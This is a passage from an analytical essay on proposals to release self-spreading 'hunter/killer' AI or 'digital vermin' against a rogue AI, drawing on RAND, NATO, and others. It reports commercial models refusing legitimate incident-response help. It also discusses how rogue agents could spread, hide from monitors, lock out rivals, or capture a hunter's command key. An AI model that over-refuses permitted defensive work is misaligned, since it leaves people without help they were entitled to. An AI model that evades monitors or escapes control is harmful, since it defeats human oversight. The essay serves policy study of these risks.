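Hugging Face used AI extensively in its defence, and none of it spread. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that an AI system sorting through security alerts helped reveal the intrusion. Hugging Face then had AI agents analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, which took hours instead of the usual days. The company also fixed the flaws that had let the attacker in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen passwords.

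The commercial models Hugging Face tried first refused to help, because their safeguards could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own computers, and advised other companies to have one ready before they needed it. The author of a defensive worm would presumably meet the same refusals and, like a criminal, would turn to a model without those safeguards.

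OpenAI has since used its own models to search its research systems for flaws. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their worm to find and patch weaknesses before a malicious worm arrives, and recommend that organisations use AI this way on their own networks. Aitel proposed something similar in 2005, but the program could now find weaknesses nobody had listed for it. An organisation could put controls on its own host computers, beyond the agent's reach. It could also start an agent on each of its machines directly, so there would be less need for the program to copy itself.

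## Proposals to send self-spreading AI against rogue AI

Hugging Face could repair its own systems, so its defensive AI never had to leave them. A rogue AI that had copied itself onto machines around the world would be harder to remove, because no single defender would own those machines. A few people have proposed sending other AI programs against it. RAND's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), the most detailed assessment, compares two such programs with shutting down the internet and detonating nuclear weapons high above the earth.

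### The other last resorts

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist, told Vox in *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without asking whether they would work. He considered only the worst case, in which a rogue AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens a catastrophe. He looked only for measures the United States could take alone and at short notice. Those conditions exclude cutting the power to a data centre or dividing up a network, although he thinks such steps are probably critical to any real response.

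A nuclear warhead exploded high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse, which can destroy electronics by inducing high voltages in their wiring. The pulse is strong over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take some 150 warheads. A building with metal walls and no windows would still weaken the field tenfold. The pulses might therefore leave many data centres working while destroying the power grid that people need. Other nuclear powers would also struggle to tell the explosions from the start of a war.

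An internet shutdown would disable fewer machines, but it would probably be incomplete. Nine of the 12 organisations that run the root servers of the internet's naming system have their headquarters in the United States, so the US government might be able to turn those servers off. Stored copies would keep most names working for about a day, and an AI could use numerical addresses instead of names. Cutting the physical connections would mean disabling more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, and large companies also have private links. Even a complete shutdown would leave the rogue AI running on every machine it had reached, and people would have to remove it without the internet to coordinate their work.

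A spreading program could in principle remove the rogue AI, which an internet shutdown can't do, without damaging the power grid as a nuclear pulse would. Vermeer concluded that AI tools were more likely to work than the other two options, though he called them highly speculative. That ranking is only weak evidence for the AI tools, because their faults may be less well known. Engineers have studied nuclear pulses and internet routing for decades, so he could describe in detail what would go wrong with them. He had no comparable research on the AI tools and gave them about two pages.

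### Digital vermin

Vermeer's first tool adapts an idea from his colleague Edward Geist, who imagined digital organisms that escaped from a simulation into real computers. In Vermeer's version, people would deliberately release these "digital vermin," which would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and run useless calculations, leaving less computing power for a rogue AI on the same machines. He compares them to a fork bomb, a program that keeps starting copies of itself until the computer can do little else, and to malware that uses other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

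They would need at least three features:

1. They must be able to break into new systems, stay there and run.
2. They must be able to modify themselves, so that they can live on unfamiliar systems and compete with the rogue AI.
3. Ideally, they should have a kill switch, so that people can stop them once the crisis is over.

Vermeer thinks it reasonable to assume the first, because a world with such a rogue AI would presumably have the technology for breaking into machines. He adds in a footnote that this assumes the rogue AI has not found a way to close its machines to the vermin. Whether a worm could lock out its rivals also decided the races between worms, and a rogue AI would have good reason to lock others out, as Mirai and Hajime did. If it did, the vermin could occupy only machines the rogue AI had not reached, to the detriment of their owners.

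He considers the kill switch optional for two reasons. In a crisis this serious, stopping the rogue AI might matter far more than the clean-up, which could wait. The rogue AI might also discover the switch and use it against the vermin.

Signed commands like Wifatch's would weaken the second reason, because a rogue AI would have to steal the key or trick the person who held it. Vermeer does not discuss a greater difficulty. If the vermin modify themselves as they spread, some copies will sooner or later lose the switch by accident. A stop command would then kill every copy except those, which nobody could stop.

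The basic mechanism also has a problem. Computers share processor time among the programs that are ready to run. If each process gets an equal share, the vermin must run 99 processes for every one of the rogue AI's to hold it to 1 per cent, and they would slow the owner's programs just as much. Unlike Welchia, which slowed networks by mistake, vermin would slow computers by design, including those in hospitals. A rogue AI with full control of a machine could also stop the vermin's processes.

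Occupying memory might work better, since a program that already held much of a processor's memory might keep an AI model like the Toronto worm's from loading. The vermin would have to arrive before the rogue AI. They would also have to stay, because any copy of it that survived elsewhere could move onto a machine they left.

### Hunter/killer AI

The second tool, hunter/killer AI, would spread in search of the rogue AI and remove it from infected machines. It would need the same ability to break in, and it would have to be capable enough to disrupt, contain or eradicate an adaptable opponent with a lot of computing power. It would also have to remain under human control or at least share human aims.

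Vermeer suspects that the last two requirements may be incompatible. A hunter that must wait for approval or use only certain methods is at a disadvantage against an opponent without those limits. Giving the hunter the same independence would remove the disadvantage, but people would then have released a second AI that they could not reliably control. He considers having another AI supervise the hunter, but thinks this might also restrict it too much. He calls both of his programs "tool AI", meaning narrow models with little or no agency, but the term hardly fits a program that evolves or one that may need as much independence as a rogue AI.

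He is hopeful mainly because the defenders could have more computing power. A rogue AI might have to gather it from scattered machines while their owners tried to remove the AI, whereas governments and companies could give the AI hunting it whole data centres.

A counter-worm released late cannot catch up by spreading at the same speed as its target if each new copy adds attacking strength. The Toronto worm's copies, however, shared a fixed amount of computing power. If a rogue AI and a hunter were both limited in this way, each would take unclaimed machines in proportion to its computing power. A hunter with nine times the rogue AI's computing power would take nine of every ten machines that neither had reached, however few copies it started with.

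The advantage may be smaller in practice, because a rogue AI could buy processors as well as steal them. According to the Longterm Wiki's summary of METR's research, rogue agents could earn money through fraud, buy hardware through shell companies and run it in hidden clusters that the authorities could not realistically find. METR's researchers disagreed about how likely a barely capable agent was to reach a dangerous scale, which they put at more than 10,000 Nvidia H100 processors. A hunter would find such a cluster no more easily than the authorities would, and computing power does not help it enter a machine with no open way in.

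A hunter that can use data centres also has less reason to spread. Its AI model could run there and reach into infected machines over the network, much as Cao and colleagues' server was meant to do with cameras. Copies on captured machines would have the same poor hardware as the rogue AI's copies. The AI would also be easier to stop in the data centre, because its operators could turn it off there. This arrangement would fail if the rogue AI controlled the network between the data centre and the infected machines, and only then would a hunter that carried its own AI model be clearly better.

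Vermeer suggests combining the options, for example by sending in the AI tools and then shutting down the internet to keep the rogue AI from spreading. He does not address the problem that the shutdown would also keep the tools from spreading and cut them off from their operators.

### Patrols and immune systems

In early 2026, Rick Smith's *The AI Kill Switch is Dead* proposed a standing team of government and company experts, possibly under DARPA, with "Hunter AIs" that would patrol the internet and neutralise groups of rogue agents. Smith was worried about OpenClaw, a program that lets anyone run an AI agent on a home computer, because no company can turn off an agent that uses a freely available model. He also proposed regular drills and a hotline to a similar team in China.

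Smith does not explain how the hunters would get into people's computers or whether they would copy themselves. Two of his readers raised objections that apply either way. One doubted that a team led by people could keep up with agents that multiply, and preferred limiting access to powerful AI in advance. The other imagined a hunter that responded to a false alarm by shutting down critical infrastructure. An older forum post, *Environments for killing AIs*, suggested that several AIs could agree to limit how quickly they improved themselves and act together against any that broke the agreement. People would then have to rely on the AIs to enforce the agreement and to identify correctly which of them had broken it.

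Smith described his plan as part of a "digital immune system". Nouri (2025), in *To defend against malicious AI*, used the same phrase for a different proposal, in which organisations would install AI that learns how their systems normally behave and responds within moments to anything unusual. A model built into the controls of a power grid could catch malicious code at a substation before it damaged equipment, and one in a laboratory could stop an order for dangerous DNA. Banks already use simpler systems of this type against card fraud.

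Under Nouri's proposal, organisations would choose, test and install the defensive software themselves, rather than have it copy itself from one machine to another. He wanted the government to help small utilities and schools do the same. His main worry about the software was that somebody might tamper with it, since it would sit deep inside important systems. The comparison to an immune system suits his plan better than Smith's, because an immune system works inside the body it belongs to.

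Much recent writing about defensive agents likewise assumes that the network's owner has let them in. *Hiding in the AI Traffic* (2025) describes an agent that lives on a network, feeds false data to an attacking AI and blocks its exploits with small, quick fixes. *Hephaestus* (2026) proposes "resilient agent legions", large and varied groups of defensive agents spread across a network, but requires that somebody govern the group and limit its size. Such agents may act on their own without being released onto strangers' systems, but they still raise legal questions because, as *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* points out, most existing rules assume that a person reviews an incident and authorises the response.

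A NATO research group produced the fullest design for an agent of this kind. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2018) describes software that would hunt for enemy malware on military vehicles, ships and drones. The agent could delete or quarantine programs only on the computer where it was running, and only under rules of engagement. The group wanted a remote controller to watch, direct and update the agent, but accepted that jamming or radio silence would often make this impossible.

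They also admitted that the agent might break the computer it was defending. They thought the risk worth taking on a battlefield, where doing nothing could lead to deaths. Their agents would have an owner's permission, run on known hardware and act within a narrow area, but the group still could not promise that the agents would do no harm. Vermeer's hunter would have none of these advantages.

Some critics think building such agents is itself dangerous. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that software that escapes control can keep copying itself, while a military robot would soon run out of fuel and ammunition. They expect governments to want autonomous cyber weapons as a deterrent and to deploy them before testing them fully. They also recommend research into AI that could weaken a rogue military agent,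 though that AI might belong to the category they warn about, depending on how much it could do by itself.

*Autonomous Cyber Defense*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, leaves open whether anyone can develop defensive agents without also developing offensive ones. Hunter/killer AI plainly has to be offensive, because it must first break into machines. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that defenders need this ability because safeguards on commercial models fail against attackers with enough resources. That is a reasonable case for using such agents to test one's own systems, but releasing them on other people's systems needs a separate argument.

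### What officials asked for

RAND had already simulated a rogue-AI attack with people who had government experience. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises, held from the spring of 2025, in which participants played the American president's senior security advisers. In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the advisers learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

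Current or former officials filled 17 of the 50 places, including every place in the fourth group. Analysts from RAND and other research organisations filled the rest. The exercises are therefore at best a rough guide to what a government would do.

All four groups wanted to attack the rogue AI but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Smith and colleagues do not record anyone proposing a self-spreading AI, but at least some participants in every group wanted AI for cyberdefence and plans for developing and deploying it quickly. They also wanted backups for critical infrastructure, a way to shut down particular systems, and rules of engagement for fighting a rogue AI.

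Before they knew who was responsible, the participants favoured incompatible responses. An attack by China would have called for military preparations around Taiwan, while a rogue AI would have called for working with China to lock down networks. Releasing a hunter AI in the first week would have meant guessing that a rogue AI was responsible. If the guess was wrong, American software would have been breaking into machines in many countries to look for an AI that wasn't there.

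A week may also be optimistic, since OpenAI took about that long to connect the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents, even though it had their records.

Two of the groups discussed whether the public should help by destroying dangerous machines. Some participants compared this to civil defence, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis. Neither group reached agreement. Neither seems to have discussed a privately released AI that hunts rogue AI, but anyone who released one would be making the same decision for far more people.

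### Inspection before repair

The usual reply to comparisons with Welchia is that an AI agent can inspect a machine before changing it. The agent could find out what the machine does, check for a backup, choose a suitable fix and wait until nobody is using the machine. If the fix failed, it could stop and undo its changes. No earlier counter-worm could do all this, and these abilities would probably have prevented most of Welchia's mistakes.

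However, it can do most of this only after it has broken in, and the break-in itself can damage a machine, as seems to have happened a few times in the Toronto experiment. Careful inspection would also make a slow process slower, and its operators would be under pressure to skip the checks during an emergency.

A defensive AI would find it harder to identify its targets than the worms did. Wifatch could look for the signatures of known malware, but a rogue AI might use the same freely available model as thousands of law-abiding people, and the files on a machine do not show whether anyone intended the agent to do what it is doing. Just Security adds that autonomous agents could keep changing their behaviour and command structure, which would make them harder to detect and disrupt.

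Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes a group of volunteers who traced probable AI agents to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. The volunteers could read what the agents had posted, but in most cases could not tell who was running them. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, a German researcher, found new sites within hours by giving his own agent the odd names and phrases that earlier agents had used. His agent searched public websites and did not need to enter anyone's machine.

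False alarms would be a problem for a hunter, as they were for DARPA's HACCS agents. If a rogue AI had infected one machine in 10,000, a hunter that classified 99 per cent of machines correctly from outside would flag about 100 clean machines for every infected one. A second check from inside could prevent most of the wrong removals, but the hunter would have to break into the clean machines to do it.

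Current monitoring is much less accurate than this, even where the defender runs the system. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports a test in which Anthropic's monitor examined 40 simulated attacks ten times each. It caught 8 every time and missed half every time. Anthropic designed the attacks for the test, so the figures are weak evidence about ordinary misbehaviour, but a rogue AI trying to survive would also make itself hard to detect.

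### Keeping the machine clean

A hunter AI's repairs could last longer than Hajime's, because it could install whatever patch a machine needed, replace stolen passwords and make the changes survive a restart. But the rogue AI could then look for a weakness that the hunter had missed, so the hunter would have to stay on the machine to guard it, perhaps for as long as any copy of the rogue AI existed. The owner would then have a different unwanted AI on the machine, with no date set for its removal.

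Rogue AI also differs from worms in a way that helps defenders. A worm can run on a neglected router, but a capable AI model needs expensive processors, and most of those are in data centres where staff can patch or disconnect them. If staff cleaned or disconnected these machines, any copies left on small devices could do little, unless the rogue AI had processors of its own.

### The command channel and recall

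A hunter that its operators can stop has to accept commands, so whoever holds the key to those commands controls it. Hajime's key controlled some tens of thousands of routers. A hunter's key would control a fleet built to break into almost anything, and the rogue AI might be good at stealing it. Even without the key, a rogue AI that captured a copy of the hunter could study its methods and use them, which Blaster could not do with Welchia.

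AI companies are building better ways to stop their agents, but these depend on controlling the systems the agents run on. Under a new procedure at OpenAI, described by Axios, a monitoring system alerts staff, who must pause the suspicious activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A product from Salesforce's MuleSoft blocks the passwords and permissions an agent needs. Neither method would work on a defensive AI that had spread to strangers' machines and could find its own passwords there.

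In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed a more general control, under which advanced AI chips would run only with a valid licence. Withdrawing the licence would stop whatever was using the chips, including a rogue AI, without sending anything after it. Neither a hunter nor its opponent could easily rewrite this off switch. Versions of the technology exist, but designers would have to make them much harder to bypass, and the countries with access to advanced AI chips would have to agree to build the technology into all of them. Chips already sold without it would remain uncontrolled.

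### Consent, at home and abroad

Wifatch could only leave a message where hardly anyone would see it. An AI agent could find the owner's email address, explain the problem in the owner's language and answer questions. It could ask permission first and act only if nobody replied. Teixeira, Echegoyen and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of defensive and malicious worm co-propagation across networked systems*, still list the autonomy of white worms as an ethical and legal concern. Better messages would ease that concern only a little. Simulations of "ethical" worms suggest that even a short wait gives the malicious worm a long lead. If an unknown AI emailed people just after entering their computers, many would also reasonably suspect fraud.

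Governments could ask the owners of large data centres, which hold the machines that matter most, to agree before a crisis to an emergency inspection by a named program with a published signature. The program would then not have to break in. This arrangement would resemble Bontchev's system of signed invitations.

The reaction of other countries is a greater obstacle. Vermeer chose options the United States could carry out alone, and he discusses the risk of retaliation for using nuclear pulses but not for using hunter/killer AI. Software that broke into Chinese power stations would be hard to distinguish from an attack, whatever Washington said about it. Participants in all four RAND exercises thought cooperation with China would be vital against a rogue AI, and releasing hunter/killer AI without warning could make that cooperation impossible. Vermeer concludes that planning with other countries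 before a crisis would make better options available.

### What an emergency would justify

The strongest reply is that these objections matter little if the alternative is a catastrophe. Almost everyone would accept outages like Welchia's to stop an AI that threatened millions of lives, and few would insist on getting every device owner's permission first.

This is right as far as it goes, and a little arithmetic shows how far that is. Let L be the harm of the catastrophe and H the ordinary harm of releasing a hunter. Let r be the chance that the alarm is real, s the chance that the hunter then prevents a catastrophe that nothing else would have prevented, and c the chance that the hunter causes one just as bad. Releasing it reduces the expected harm only if:

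rs > H/L + c

If the catastrophe is a million times worse than the ordinary harm, H/L is one in a million, so the harms for which people criticised Welchia hardly affect the decision, as the reply claims. The decision then depends on whether rs is larger than c. If the alarm has an even chance of being real and the hunter has one chance in ten of making the difference, the chance that it causes a catastrophe itself must be below 5 per cent.

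For Welchia, c was practically zero, because the worm could only do what its author had programmed. Nobody knows what c is for an AI independent enough to defeat a rogue AI, and the evidence from 2026 gives no reason to assume it is small. If Vermeer is right that control and effectiveness may exclude each other, making the hunter more capable raises both s and c.

The chance of success is just as uncertain. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026) warns that self-sustaining rogue agents could be extremely difficult to detect and counter, which would lower s for any tool. Blaster did not react to Welchia, but a rogue AI could respond within minutes and try to make the hunter look like the greater danger. Researchers could estimate some of this by testing a hunter against another agent on a closed network, where the machines need careful repair and the opponent tries to turn the hunter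 against its operators.
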